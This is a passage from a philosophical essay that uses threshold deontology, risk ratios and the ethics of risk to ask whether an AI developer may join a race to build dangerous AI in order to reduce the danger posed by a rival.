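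Cook quotes Alexander's own version, in which the police may torture one innocent person to save 100 lives but no fewer. A terrorist has hidden a bomb near 99 hostages. The police trick a man in a wheelchair into moving close enough for the bomb to kill him, which brings the number of lives at risk to 100. They then torture the terrorist's innocent mother until her son reveals where the bomb is. The man had already been near enough to risk injury, so the trick may even have left him better off.

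Cook replies that the police wrong the man by luring him, because they use him as a means of making it permissible to use someone else. The lives at stake are barely enough to justify the torture, so they cannot justify a second infringement as well. A million lives could justify both. Cook also agrees with Alexander that people cannot create a threshold by volunteering for danger, so the torture would still be wrong if the man had come closer at the police's request.

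This explains why the trick is wrong, but the puzzle remains. On Cook's account, the police may torture the mother once the man is in place, even though they were wrong to put him there. If he had arrived by accident, nobody would have wronged him, and the mother would have lost her protection because of a stranger's mistake. However, a consequentialist has to accept similar changes, since killing one hostage to save one other gains nothing, but killing one to save two is a duty. Nobody finds that mysterious, because two deaths are worse than one. The hundredth hostage troubles us because we cannot say why 100 lives are enough and 99 are not. So the objection is forceful mostly because we suspect that the number is arbitrary.

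In another of Alexander's cases, the police begin torturing a terrorist when 100 hostages are in danger, and he gives up the location of one. Only 99 are now at risk, so it seems that the police must stop, having tortured someone to save a single life. Cook says they should continue, because what justifies the torture is that the whole of it will save 100 people. His answer does not cover a case in which one hostage escapes without help just after the torture starts. The torture can then save only 99 people, so under a sharp threshold of 100 the police must stop, and the other hostages die because one escaped. A moderate deontologist who wants to avoid this result needs a less sharp threshold.

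Alexander also asks whether police who torture the terrorist's brother and sister together to save 100 people violate the rights of both or of only one, and if only one, which. A ratio of 100 lives per victim suggests that they wrong both. Torturing two people would require saving 200 lives, so the plan as a whole is unjustified. Alexander could reply that torturing either one alone would have been permissible, but the police did not choose that plan.

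### Why any number looks arbitrary

Alexander asks whether the threshold for killing is 2 lives saved, or 20, or 200, or 2,000, and why. Ellis turns the question into an argument that the moderate view is incoherent. He finds four claims that its defenders seem bound to accept:

1. There is some number of lives at which the murder becomes right.
2. Any way of choosing that number is arbitrary.
3. That number marks the difference between a wrong act and a right one.
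4. The difference between right and wrong cannot be arbitrary.

The four claims cannot all be true. Most of Ellis's article defends the second. A deontologist believes that murder is wrong in itself, whatever its results, while the hostages' deaths matter because they are a bad result that someone could prevent. Ellis thinks that these two kinds of consideration are incommensurable, meaning that no common scale can weigh them. He contrasts the rule against murder with speed limits. If you drive too fast on an empty road to get a heart attack patient to hospital, people may disagree about whether you were justified, but they know what to argue about, because the speed limit and your reason for breaking it both aim to protect life. The deontologist's rule against murder has no such further purpose, so nobody can check whether breaking it would serve one better.

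A common response is that a wise person can judge when the stakes are high enough, even without a formula. Ellis dismisses this as bluff, because judgement must be based on something, and nobody has said which facts about Act 27 could show that the change happens there. He also considers whether there might be an unknown reason. People who think that a foetus becomes a person at a precise moment can sensibly say that they do not know the moment, since there may be hidden facts about what a person is. But the scale of harm in Act 27 is not hidden, since we already know that one person will die and 27 will live.

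Someone who says that the murder stays wrong however many lives it would save, but that at some point you have to commit it, must still explain how many lives are enough to require it.

### The reply from vagueness

Many philosophers reject Ellis's first claim and say that no single number marks the change. No particular hair makes the difference between being bald and not being bald. In the same way, Act 1 could be clearly wrong and Act 400 clearly right, with unclear cases between them. Ellis accepts that wrongness could change gradually. One could even imagine a case between saving 56 people and saving 57, such as saving 56 people and the manuscript of a good novel, so the series could be as smooth as the spectrum from red to orange.

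But Ellis points out that the vague zone must also lie somewhere. We may have to choose arbitrarily where red ends, but we could not choose a point in the middle of the blues, because people agree widely about colours and their agreement settles what counts as red. Agreement cannot settle a moral question this way, because anyone must be able to ask whether their whole society is mistaken. If everybody placed the change roughly between 50 and 60 and nobody could say why, he would find that as mysterious as agreement on exactly 50.

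If the threshold is a vague zone, one hostage's escape cannot turn a clearly permissible act into a clearly wrong one. This removes the last-hostage puzzles but leaves a deeper objection, because the moderate deontologist still has to explain why the zone lies at fifty lives rather than five thousand.

Ellis's argument also has a limit. Many people are confident both that the surgeon may not kill one to save five and that Janik may kill one to save millions. If they are right about both, killing must become permissible somewhere between those cases, whether or not anyone can explain where. Ellis could answer that they should give up one of the two convictions and accept either absolutism or consequentialism, but he finds both views hard to believe. He proposes instead to model morality on law. A legislature that had to say when killing is justified would derive a rough range from the purpose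 of the law and then pick a point within it. This allows a position between absolutism and consequentialism, but it replaces the idea that murder is wrong in itself with the idea that the rule against it serves an aim.

### Moore and Hurd on stringency

Michael Moore defended thresholds in a 1989 article on torture, a defence that Alexander criticized. Moore once compared a threshold to a dam, an image he credited to the philosopher Joseph Raz. Bad consequences rise like water behind the dam and change what you may do only when they spill over the top. The image is open to Alexander's complaint that thresholds are ad hoc, and that deontologists add them to avoid embarrassing cases.

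In *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology* (2018), Moore replies that the constraint wins in ordinary cases because the more stringent obligation prevails. The surgeon must not kill to save five people because the duty not to kill is more stringent than any duty to save them. When millions of lives are at stake, the duty to save them is more stringent, and it prevails for the same reason. The threshold is the point at which the duty to save becomes the more stringent one, so a deontologist can accept it without adding anything to the theory.

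This is a good answer to the charge that thresholds are ad hoc. It would also defeat Ellis's argument if both obligations could be ranked on one scale of stringency, because the two considerations would then be commensurable. But Moore recognises that he must define stringency without begging the question. If "more stringent" only means "the one that ought to prevail", his account restates the verdict without explaining it.

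Heidi Hurd and Moore give some independent support for such a scale in *The Ethical Implications of Proportioning Punishment to Deontological Desert* (2021). They argue that if punishment should be proportional to what people deserve, moral rules cannot all have the same categorical force. We punish murder more severely than theft because it is a graver wrong. This favours a threshold that rises with the gravity of the wrong, and it counts against the idea that weighing is foreign to deontology. But sentencing compares wrongs with one another. Even if we knew that murder was a hundred times as grave as assault, we could not work out how many lives would justify a murder unless we already knew how many would justify an assault.

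### Cook on shared judgments

Cook accepts that constraints and consequences are incommensurable but still tries to locate the threshold. He first replaces the tipping point with a range. Using Ellis's series, he suggests that murder might be wrong before Act 50, optional from Act 50 to Act 100, and obligatory after that. If L and U are the lower and upper limits of the range, the act is wrong when A is less than L, optional when A is between L and U, and required when A is greater than U. A defender of the race therefore has to show that A reaches L to claim that a developer *may* build, and that A exceeds U to claim that a responsible developer *must* build.

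People's considered moral judgments would then fix the two limits. Researchers would present people with many invented cases and find the point at which, on average, they become unsure whether the killing is wrong, and the point at which they become sure that it is required. Cook thinks this average would not be arbitrary, because moderate deontology exists to give structure to commonsense morality and there are no other facts it must fit. Alexander wrote that even if almost everyone's intuition favoured a threshold of 56, he would want a deeper explanation of why that should decide the matter. Cook replies that a commonsense theory does not need one. He answers Ellis's worry about mistaken societies by saying that people can reflect, argue and revise their judgments.

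Cook's proposal could be tested and would produce numbers, but they would measure only what people think. A constraint protects a person from being sacrificed for others' gain, and most of the people Cook would ask can expect to be among those who gain. Even if they would accept killing one person to save fifty, that does not give the victim a reason to accept it. Cook also sets aside the intuitions of committed absolutists and consequentialists as contrary to common sense, which makes agreement among the rest easier to find.

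Cook's thresholds differ between cultures, which is the greatest difficulty in applying them to AI. He doubts that any culture is closer than another to the truth about when a right gives way, and he admits he has no evidence that all cultures would set high thresholds. An AI catastrophe could kill people in every culture at once. If one society would accept the danger for a tenfold reduction in harm and another only for a thousandfold reduction, Cook's method gives each its own answer and no way to choose between them.

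### Johnson on why there should be a threshold at all

Johnson looks for the reason that Cook thinks unnecessary. Deontologists commonly say that constraints express respect for persons. Johnson argues that respect also requires acknowledgment, by which she means considering people when your choice will affect them. An absolutist can say that Janik should think about the 10,001 people the bomb will kill, but if saving them requires killing the bystander, nothing about them, including their number, could change the absolutist's decision. Johnson thinks it somewhat insincere to claim to take people into account on those terms. In her view, to acknowledge them properly, Janik must be willing to let their fate change what he does in at least some situations.

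The constraint and the threshold then have the same source, which helps answer Alexander's charge that people become expendable resources once the number is reached. Janik responds to the dignity of the bystander as well as that of the 10,001. Johnson argues that the threshold for killing is high because actively harming someone is a much greater failure of respect than allowing harm.

An absolutist can reply that the 10,001 people do make a difference to what an absolutist would do in many situations. If giving money or running into a burning building would save them, the absolutist may well have to do it. Johnson needs to show that they must sometimes make a difference even when saving them would violate a constraint, which the absolutist denies. Her argument is more persuasive for someone who already doubts that one person's right could outweigh millions of deaths. It shows such a person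 how to accept an exception without giving up the reason for having constraints.

Johnson leaves the question of where the exception begins to reflective equilibrium, the process of adjusting principles and judgments about cases until they fit together. This approach does not meet Ellis's and Alexander's demand for a reason behind any particular number or range.

Because nobody can locate the threshold, the fifth premise of the race argument, that the reduction in danger passes the threshold, is very hard to establish in a close case. A developer would need to avert so much more harm than it causes that its act would pass at any threshold a reasonable moderate might accept. In Nagel's example, that means saving fifty lives for each life taken. A moderate who sets the threshold for torture at a thousand lives, and thinks killing is at least as grave, would require at least a thousand. A developer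 might hope for a lower figure because it does not use anyone's death as a means, but it would have to defend that figure too.

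## What happens to the threshold when both sides are only risks?

In the hostage cases, the agent is certain to kill someone and to save others. A developer that joins an AI race may do neither. It creates one risk of catastrophe and reduces another. In the company version of the race argument, both are risks of the same catastrophe, which at worst would kill everyone.

A fixed threshold protects no one here, because almost any reduction in the risk of extinction would meet it. Suppose a moderate deontologist requires a net saving of 49 lives before anyone may kill, and counts expected deaths. With eight billion people alive, lowering the chance of extinction by one in a hundred million saves 80 expected lives, which meets the threshold. Häggström mentions an estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that ten quadrillion people could live on Earth in the future. If they count too, a reduction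 of one in a hundred trillion would be enough.

The moderate might reply that extinction is plainly bad enough to override a right, so averting it must pass the threshold. But the developer's own AI may also cause extinction, so building it is as grave an act as any. That leaves only the two risks to compare, either by their ratio or by their difference. The size of the catastrophe does not affect the ratio. A developer that averts an 8% chance of extinction by imposing a 5% chance has a ratio of 1.6, whether extinction means eight billion deaths or ten quadrillion lost lives.

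### A worked comparison

The figures in this example are invented. If a developer abstains, there is a 90% chance that a rival builds dangerous AI, which would carry a 20% chance of extinction, so the total risk of extinction is 18%. If the developer joins, it and the rival each have a 50% chance of finishing first, and whoever finishes second builds nothing dangerous. The developer's AI would carry a 10% chance of extinction and the rival's would still carry 20%, so they contribute 5 and 10 percentage points, for a total of 15%.

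Joining has lowered the total risk by 3 percentage points, or 240 million expected deaths, which would satisfy a consequentialist. A threshold deontologist looks at how the developer achieved the reduction. The developer averted 8 points of the rival's risk (18 minus 10) by imposing 5 points of its own, so the ratio of risk averted to risk imposed is 1.6.

Whether 1.6 is enough depends on how much worse it is to cause a death than to let one happen. Lazar and Graham (2019), in *Deontological decision theory and lesser-evil options*, think that you may turn a runaway trolley towards one person to save five, but probably not towards two. If so, the required ratio lies between 2.5 and 5, and the developer's 1.6 is too low. They disagree about the exact weight, and say that their argument would work as well with four people on the side track. Someone who objects only when there are four, a ratio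 of 1.25, could accept 1.6. But a developer may need a higher ratio than the person at the trolley switch, because the developer creates a new danger.

In general, let *q* be the chance that the rival builds if the developer abstains, *r* the risk from the rival's system in that case, and *s* the risk from it in a race. Let *p* be the developer's chance of finishing first and *d* the risk from its own system. The imposed risk is *p* × *d*, and the averted risk is *q* × *r* − (1 − *p*) × *s*. If *k* is the required ratio, joining is permissible only if

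*d* ≤ [*q* × *r* − (1 − *p*) × *s*] / (*k* × *p*).

With a required ratio of 5, the developer must reduce its own system's risk from 10% to 3.2%. The risk must fall to 0.32% under Nagel's figure of fifty lives saved for each life taken, and to 0.016% under a ratio of a thousand. The result depends heavily on the replacement claim. If the developer joins, somebody is certain to build, which removes the 10% chance that nobody would. If the rival's chance of building alone were below 75% instead of 90%, joining would increase the total danger.

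A moderate could require a minimum difference, say 5 percentage points, instead of a ratio. The developer would fail this test too, because it reduces the risk by only 3 points. But a minimum difference has the same flaw as a fixed number of lives, because it would let a developer impose a 40% chance of extinction to avert a 45% chance.

### Who is charged with a more reckless rival?

Competition may also make the rival more dangerous. If the rival cuts its testing short to keep up, and the risk from its system rises from 20% to 26%, that system contributes 13 points to the total risk instead of 10. The total then returns to 18%, which cancels the developer's gain.

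| What happens | Risk from developer | Risk from rival | Total | Averted risk | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer abstains | 0 | 18% | 18% | none | none |
| Developer joins at 10% | 5% | 10% | 15% | 8 points | 1.6 |
| Developer joins at 3.2% | 1.6% | 10% | 11.6% | 8 points | 5 |
| Developer joins at 10%, rival rises to 26% | 5% | 13% | 18% | 5 points | 1 |
| Developer joins at 3.2%, rival rises to 26% | 1.6% | 13% | 14.6% | 5 points | 3.1 |

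The developer has to count the increase in risk from the rival's decision to cut its tests, even though the rival is to blame for that decision. The developer takes credit for making the rival less likely to finish first, so it must also accept a deduction for making the rival's system more dangerous. The table subtracts this increase from the averted risk.

A stricter critic would add the increase to the imposed risk, because the developer could foresee that joining would provoke it. In the last row of the table, the increase is 3 points, so the developer's imposed risk would be 4.6 points and its averted risk 8, and the ratio would fall from 3.1 to 1.7. A moderate who requires a ratio of 3 would permit joining on the original count but forbid it on the stricter one, although the total danger is 14.6% and the net reduction 3.4 points on both. To apply a ratio, people therefore have to agree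 on who is responsible for which risks, as well as on the probabilities.

### Multiplying a wrong by its probability

These calculations treat a 5% chance of a grave wrong as 5% of the wrong. Lazar defends this reasoning, which he calls linear discounting. Under it, the reasons for or against an act in a possible state of the world count in proportion to that state's probability. A deontologist can still give extra weight to harm the agent causes. If causing an extinction weighs five times as much as failing to prevent one, the case against joining the race has a weight of 25 and the case for it has a weight of 8, so the developer should abstain.

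People often defend such calculations by saying they produce the best results in the long run. Lazar rejects that defence because deontologists do not think good results always justify the means. The defence would be weak here anyway, since humanity can lose this gamble only once. He argues instead that anything else that matters about a risk can be counted in the weight given to the wrong. For example, he thinks a soldier who kills an innocent person does a worse wrong the more likely the victim was to be innocent, because taking a larger risk shows more disrespect. On that view, a developer that doubles the risk from its own system more than doubles the case against it.

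Lazar also suggests that people should be more cautious when the worst outcome is very bad. This caution doesn't favour abstaining in the worked example, because extinction is the worst outcome of both choices and joining makes it less likely. But uncertainty about the figures may favour abstaining. Lazar notes that many people would give more weight to outcomes whose probabilities they know more precisely. A developer can test its own system but mostly has to guess at its rival's, so someone with this attitude would give less weight to the 8 averted points than to the 5 imposed ones.

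### A cut-off on the probability

A deontologist who dislikes multiplying might return to a cut-off, and call an act wrong only if its chance of violating a constraint exceeds some limit. Tarsney's *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists* discusses a case that the philosophers Frank Jackson and Michael Smith devised against this proposal. Two skiers are about to set off separate avalanches that will each kill ten people, and you can stop each skier only by shooting him. You may shoot a skier who is trying to murder people but not one who is unaware of the danger, and you don't know which kind each skier is. Suppose the limit is 10% and each skier has an independent 9% chance of being innocent. The proposal then permits shooting either one. But if you shoot both, the chance that you kill at least one innocent person is about 17%, so shooting both is wrong even though shooting either one alone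 is permissible.

The same trouble arises in the race. With a limit of 8%, the developer may join, because joining carries only a 5% chance that its AI will destroy humanity. But if it finishes first, it may not release the system, which was its purpose in joining, because releasing it carries a 10% chance.

Lazar also objects that the verdict depends on how finely someone divides up the possibilities. A firefighter who may ignore any possibility below 1% could split "the weather turns bad" into many precise changes of wind and temperature, until each was unlikely enough to ignore. A developer could do the same by listing an engineered pandemic, an attack on power grids and a hundred other disasters separately.

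A cut-off on the developer's own risk also leaves out the rival's risk. With a limit of 4%, the developer could not join the race even if joining reduced the total risk from 18% to its own 5%. With a limit of 12%, it could join even if that raised the total. So for a deontologist who uses only a cut-off, the race argument makes no difference to which risks, small or large, are permitted.

### The 2% limit, one release at a time

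Aaronson's 2% is a cut-off of this kind, meant for AI development as a whole. Häggström warns against applying it to each release separately because the risks accumulate. If each release carries an independent 2% risk, the chance of extinction after *n* releases is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which is 18% after ten releases, passes 50% at the thirty-fifth and reaches 87% after a hundred.

To keep the total for 35 releases under 2%, each could carry a risk of at most about 0.058%, or one in 1,700. Häggström points out that the releases come from several companies, which would have to share the 2%. A company that used 1.5% on one model would leave only about 0.5% for the other 34, and nobody has the authority to divide the total among the companies.

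Tarsney's answer to the skiers would not stop this accumulation. He thinks a deontologist should judge each choice separately and base the verdict on a series of choices on those separate verdicts. You may therefore shoot both skiers, even with a single bullet, provided that you had the option of shooting either one alone. If you can only shoot both or neither, you may not shoot. Tarsney concedes that this is very counterintuitive. Applied to AI, his view implies that a company could release all 35 models at 2% each if it can decide on each one separately, but not if it had to approve the whole series at once.

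Ratios accumulate more reliably, as long as nobody counts the same benefit twice. Suppose the developer in the worked example imposes 1.6 points of risk to avert 8, a ratio of 5. It then releases four more models, each adding about 1.6 points, and defends each by citing the same rival. It has now imposed nearly 8 points in total, but it can avert the rival's 8 points only once, so the ratio for the whole series is close to 1. A developer that relies on the race argument for each new model has to show how much risk that model averts beyond what the earlier ones already averted.

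### Endangering as a different kind of act

Tenenbaum (2017), in *Action, Deontology, and Risk*, rejects multiplication altogether, though he agrees that probability matters. In his example, a driver can bring food to a famine more quickly by crossing farmland where children often play, but the driver cannot see them from the truck. Tenenbaum thinks the driver may not take the shortcut, even to relieve the famine, but probably must take it at harvest time, when a strictly enforced rule keeps the children out of the fields.

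But Tenenbaum denies that the driver should multiply anything. A deontologist who thinks lying is wrong because it is disrespectful is not trying to minimise disrespect in the world, so it is unclear what the product of a probability and a wrong would measure. He proposes that a change in risk can change the kind of act someone performs. Killing people, endangering them and exposing them to trivial risks are different acts with different rules, though the boundaries between them are vague. When you shoot at an attacker, you may expose a bystander to a trivial risk but may not seriously endanger her. If she is running into your line of fire, aiming a millimetre to one side may slightly lower the chance of hitting her, but it does not make the shot permissible. Someone who multiplies has to accept that at some point a difference that small would make it permissible.

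On this view, the developer in the worked example endangers everyone's life, rather than committing a wrong 5% as serious as causing extinction. Under one rule Tenenbaum considers, a person may endanger everyone's life only to secure a very significant good. The developer could not make a wrong act right by improving its ratio from 4.9 to 5.1.

Tenenbaum also holds that moral rules apply mainly to what people do intentionally, and that people can usually do something intentionally only if they know they can. Hosts who do not know whether a guest is vegetarian have to find out before they cook. Similarly, a developer that does not know whether its system is safe cannot intentionally release a safe one, and its first duty is to find out. If it cannot find out in time, the most it can intentionally do is release a system that may be safe, which endangers people.

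This explains why many people find it strange to calculate with extinction. It helps less with the decision, because the benefit the developer hopes for is itself only a lower chance of disaster. It is hard to judge whether a fall from 18% to 15% is significant enough without comparing it with the danger the developer adds, which requires some of the same kind of calculation.

### Can an absolutist take any risk?

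An absolutist seems to face a worse difficulty. If any chance of violating a constraint makes an act wrong, every act is forbidden, but if an act is wrong only when it is certain to violate a constraint, people may do almost anything. Lee-Stronach, in *Morality, Uncertainty*, shows that a fixed limit on risk does not solve the problem, because an absolutist who judges each act only by its own risk will reach different verdicts on the same conduct depending on whether it is described as one act or many. Lee-Stronach thinks absolutism can survive in two other forms.

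One form of absolutism ranks the right strictly above the good. You choose the act with the best prospect of being right, and consider the good it does only to break ties. If a developer acts wrongly whenever its own AI causes a catastrophe, it must abstain from AI development, however much taking part would reduce the total danger. Lee-Stronach acknowledges that this view is strict, since the slightest prospect of acting rightly outweighs any amount of good.

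In the other form, the good an act does can never count for as much as the wrong needed to achieve it, however many people benefit. Suppose that causing an extinction counts as 1 and preventing one counts for at most *b*, which is less than 1. For the developer, joining counts 0.05 against and at most 0.08 × *b* in favour, so it can be permissible if *b* is at least 0.625. The required ratio of risk averted to risk imposed is 1/*b*, so a cap of 0.2 would make it 5. An absolutist of this kind would never commit the wrong for certain, whatever good it did, but might accept a 5% chance of committing it. This absolutist can therefore agree exactly with a threshold deontologist who uses a ratio for risky choices.

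Lee-Stronach justifies both forms by denying that the good and bad features of an act simply add up. He argues that if you torture a child to make others happy, your generosity towards them has little or no moral value, because its value depends on your not having wronged anyone to help them. This is less convincing when the benefit is survival. If a developer acted wrongly to save people from a reckless rival, those people would have no reason to value their lives less because of it. Lee-Stronach could answer that he is judging the developer's beneficence, not the worth of their lives, but a critic may doubt that the morality of the developer's conduct should matter more than whether they live.

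Tarsney challenges every kind of absolutism with a series of small steps. Suppose someone may take a 1% risk of killing an innocent person in order to save ten. Then a thousand people may each do so in separate emergencies, and one person may do so a thousand times in her life. It should not matter if she takes all thousand risks at once, by pressing a thousand buttons or one button with the same effect, or if that one button is her only option, so that she makes a single choice. Nor should it matter if she learns that exactly ten of the thousand people at risk are innocent, or learns their names. But then she is killing ten known innocent people for certain to save 10,000. Tarsney thinks the absolutist's best reply is to reject the step where a thousand choices become one, though he does not find this reply attractive.

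A moderate can accept the conclusion, since it saves a thousand lives for each life taken. But if risks of death and certain deaths are so closely connected, the moderate must view the race the same way too. A 5% chance of extinction amounts to 400 million expected deaths, and an 8% chance to 640 million. Few moderates would let anyone kill 400 million people to save 640 million others. The parallel is imperfect, because those 400 million would die for other people's sake, whereas in the race the same people face both risks, but it does show how low a ratio of 1.6 is.

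### When the threshold itself is uncertain

A developer could know every probability in the example and still not know whether joining is wrong, because nobody can say exactly what ratio is required. Tarsney proposes deciding by stochastic dominance, which applies to moral doubts as well as factual ones. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value, and more likely to reach some level. Suppose one ticket pays $1 if a coin lands heads and another pays $2 if it lands tails. The tickets are equally likely to pay at least $1, but only the tails ticket can pay $2, so nobody has a good reason to choose the heads ticket.

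In Tarsney's main example, you have tickets for a big game but may have promised to help your friend Petunia paint her house. He assumes that keeping a promise is better than any other result and that breaking one is worse than any other. If you made no promise, going to the game is better than painting. Suppose there is a 50% chance that you promised. Painting then has a 50% chance of the best result, and otherwise you miss the game. Going has a 50% chance of the worst result, and otherwise you enjoy the game. For every level of value, painting is at least as likely as going to produce a result that good or better, so painting dominates and you must paint. If the chance that you promised is 49%, going is slightly more likely to produce a result at least as good as enjoying the game, so painting no longer dominates. Tarsney shows that the result also holds if promises have a very large but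 finite weight, so a moderate can use it too.

Whether the developer should join depends on what would make joining wrong. If joining is wrong only when the developer's AI causes a catastrophe, the chance of wrongdoing is 5%, and dominance does not rule out joining. But if exposing people to the danger can itself wrong them, what matters is the chance that the required ratio is higher than 1.6. The developer should abstain if it thinks that chance is at least 50%. It would be hard to think the chance is lower, since moderates commonly put the required ratio at fifty or a thousand, and even the usual trolley judgement implies more than two.

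A probability below 50% would not be enough to justify joining. Tarsney presents 50% as a minimum standard, and says that a judge should certainly worry about a 49% chance of punishing an innocent person. In his example, the limit falls to 40% when you are also unsure whether you would enjoy the game, and enough uncertainty of other kinds can bring it close to zero.

### May a developer join, or must it?

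If the developer makes its system safe enough to reach the required ratio, it is permitted to join, but that does not settle whether staying out would be wrong. Lazar and Graham argue that a lesser evil is often permissible without being obligatory. They suspect most deontologists would say that you may turn the trolley towards one person to save five, but that you may also leave it alone.

Lazar and Graham consider two ways of explaining away the judgement that turning the trolley is optional. The first is that turning it would harm you too much, since you would become a killer and might never recover. But most people would judge the case the same way if someone wiped your memory immediately afterwards, and the harm to you is small compared with the loss of six people's lives. The second is that the two choices are roughly equal, so you may take either. Lazar and Graham reply that many people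 would still call turning the trolley optional if it saved 20 people instead of five, and that the choices cannot be roughly equal with so many additional lives at stake.

Their own explanation is that an obligation is harder to justify than a permission. To show that you may harm someone, you only have to defend harming them, but to show that you must, you also have to rule out every alternative. They add that people have some protection against being sacrificed for others, which a permission to harm them weakens and an obligation to harm them weakens further. They therefore propose that you need not do what is best if it would unreasonably burden other people, just as you need not if it would unreasonably burden you.

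The philosopher Helen Frowe argued in 2018 that you must turn the trolley. As Lazar and Graham report her view, people have a duty to prevent harm when they can do so without violating anyone's rights or taking on an unreasonable burden. A justified infringement of a right is not a violation, so if saving five people justifies turning the trolley, and turning it is little burden to you, you must turn it. Lazar and Graham answer with a case in which a trolley is heading for Bill, and Bob agrees to let a bystander turn it towards him instead. Turning it would not violate Bob's rights, but they think it quite likely that the bystander doesn't have to. Frowe allows that choosing the lesser evil can be optional in other cases.

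On Frowe's principle, a careful AI company that could reach the required ratio would probably have a duty to join the race, and it could hardly object that joining was too great a sacrifice if it expected to make a profit. On Lazar and Graham's view, a company that stayed out would do nothing wrong, even though its absence left the world in more danger. If it did join, it would have to do so in the safest way available, because they hold that anyone who turns the trolley and kills the person on the side track must save as many people as possible by doing so. So if the company could reduce the risk from its own system to 3.2% without falling behind its rival, it would be wrong to release the system at 4%, even if 4% would otherwise be acceptable.

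Other people may also do more to stop an act that is merely permissible than one that is required. Lazar and Graham discuss civilians whose lives are at risk from a justified bombing raid, and suggest that the civilians would find it harder to justify fighting back if the attackers had a duty to bomb than if they only had permission. By the same reasoning, a company that merely has permission to endanger everyone has less ground to complain if a government or the public tries to stop it.

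If Frowe is right, abstaining is also morally risky, because it might be wrong. Tarsney's method would then require a developer to join if it thought joining at least as likely to be obligatory as forbidden and would otherwise prefer to join. If lesser evils of this size are instead optional, the developer can always be sure of doing no wrong by staying out.

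## Does it matter that someone else would impose the risk anyway?

The careful developer in the worked example averts 8 percentage points of risk only because a rival would probably build if it stayed out. Without the rival, the developer would just be putting everyone in danger. Some people who defend their work on AI by pointing to rivals mean that taking part changes nothing, because the danger will exist with or without them, so they have nothing to justify. Others mean that they replace a greater danger with a smaller one, which is a lesser-evil justification and has to reach the threshold. Hardly anyone would excuse a hired killer because his client would have found someone else. If that other killer would also have killed the victim's children, the hired killer would have the start of a lesser-evil justification.

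### Why a constraint binds each person separately

Constraints are agent-relative, meaning that each person has a separate duty about their own conduct. Under a constraint against killing, Ann and Carl each have a duty not to kill. An agent-neutral duty would instead give them the shared aim of minimizing killings, and Ann would have to kill whenever that prevented two killings by Carl. Nozick called this kind of morality a "utilitarianism of rights".

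In the worked example, joining the race lowers the total risk from 18% to 15%, so a developer with a duty to minimise infringements, whoever commits them, would have to join. Under an agent-relative constraint, the developer is responsible for the 5 percentage points of risk that come from its own system, even if the rival is reckless. A moderate counts the danger from the rival as a reason to join, but only as part of what might justify the infringement.

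*Paradox of Deontology* (Hurley 2013) describes the standard puzzle about such constraints. A person could violate one victim's rights and thereby stop two other people from doing the same to two more victims. Most people think she must not do it. But if these violations are bad enough to forbid, it seems odd to forbid one that would result in fewer of them overall.

A deontologist can reply that the puzzle rests on mistaking rights for goals. Someone who keeps a promise to a friend is not trying to maximise the number of promises kept, and would not break this one to get two strangers to keep theirs. This describes how constraints work but does not explain why morality should contain them. The philosopher Frances Kamm justifies them by appeal to the victim's status. If Ann may kill one person to prevent five killings, then everyone, including the five, is someone whom others may kill for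 that purpose. Murderers terribly wrong the five by killing them, but that does not make it permissible to treat people that way. A critic can answer that people also matter as possible beneficiaries of rescue, which was Johnson's point about acknowledgment. Johnson's point supports a threshold, but Kamm's reply still stands below it.

### What should onlookers hope for?

Bruns (2021) distinguishes readings of the paradox that concern people's goals, their preferences and the value of outcomes. The philosopher Richard Chappell developed the version about preferences, first in *The Cost of Constraints* (2021) and then in a published paper that he summarises in *No-one can reasonably want others to successfully follow it*. Chappell compares four outcomes of a case in which five murderers are each about to kill someone, and a sixth person, Protagonist, may be able to stop them by killing an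 innocent bystander.

- **Five Killings:** Protagonist does nothing, and the five murders go ahead.
- **One Killing to Prevent Five:** Protagonist kills the bystander, and the five survive.
- **Failed Prevention:** Protagonist kills the bystander to save the five, but they die too.
- **Six Killings:** Protagonist kills the bystander for fun, and the five murders go ahead.

Deontologists think Protagonist should do nothing. If onlookers should want people to act rightly, they should prefer Five Killings to One Killing to Prevent Five. But once Protagonist has killed the bystander, onlookers should hope very strongly that the rescue works, because failure would mean five more murders. So One Killing to Prevent Five must be better than Failed Prevention by much more than a single murder. Failed Prevention is no worse than Six Killings, since the same people die and Protagonist at least meant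 well. So Five Killings must also be better than Six Killings by much more than a single murder, which is impossible because they differ by only one murder.

Kieran Setiya, who defends constraints, argued that when only a wrongful killing could save the five, "the damage has been done", and the killing just adds another death. Chappell replies that if so, saving the five would gain little, and that nobody can accept this.

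Thresholds make the difficulty worse. Suppose killing one person becomes permissible only when it would save at least 50. Onlookers should then still prefer 49 murders to one killing that would prevent them. If that killing fails to prevent them, there are 50 murders. Success therefore means 49 fewer murders than failure, yet this difference must matter less than the difference between 49 murders and 50.

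Chappell concludes that deontologists can keep their constraints only by giving up the idea that others should want people to respect them. On the remaining view, which he calls "quiet" deontology, Protagonist must not kill, but everyone else should hope that he does. Chappell finds this view hard to live with, because its defenders would have to regret right actions and have little reason to encourage them. A commenter answered that quiet deontologists could still promote constraints in public, since violations seldom help in real life. Chappell broadly agreed, but doubted that this would extend to high-stakes public policy.

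A deontologist might also refuse to combine the comparisons, since it isn't obvious that they must form a single ranking. Wanting Protagonist to hold back is a preference between his options, while wanting the rescue to succeed is a preference between two results of a choice he has already made. The drawback of refusing is that how strongly an onlooker should prefer one future to another would depend on what somebody could have done about it.

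If quiet deontology is right, it undercuts a natural defence of AI companies, which is that people are glad a careful one exists. Carlsmith says he feels worse when he imagines the AI industry without Anthropic than with it. He could be right to feel that way even if Anthropic was wrong to join the race. Chappell's onlookers are impartial, but he allows that someone whose own child is among the five may also hope for the killing. Everyone has that kind of stake in whether AI causes a catastrophe, so the fact that many people are glad a careful company exists is weak evidence that it was entitled to endanger them.

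### George fills a vacancy

In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams described a chemist called George, who has just finished his doctorate and cannot find a job. His health is poor, he has small children, and the family is under strain because his wife has to go out to work. An older chemist offers him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George says he cannot accept because he opposes such weapons. The older chemist answers that the research will continue anyway, and that if George declines, the job will go to a man with no scruples who would pursue the research more zealously. He is offering George the job partly because this other man's zeal alarms him.

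A utilitarian would say that George should obviously take the job, since his family would gain and the research would go more slowly. Williams denied that this was obvious. Under utilitarianism, George is as responsible for what the zealous man would do as for what he does himself, and must abandon his deepest commitments whenever other people's plans make that efficient. Williams thought this left no room for integrity.

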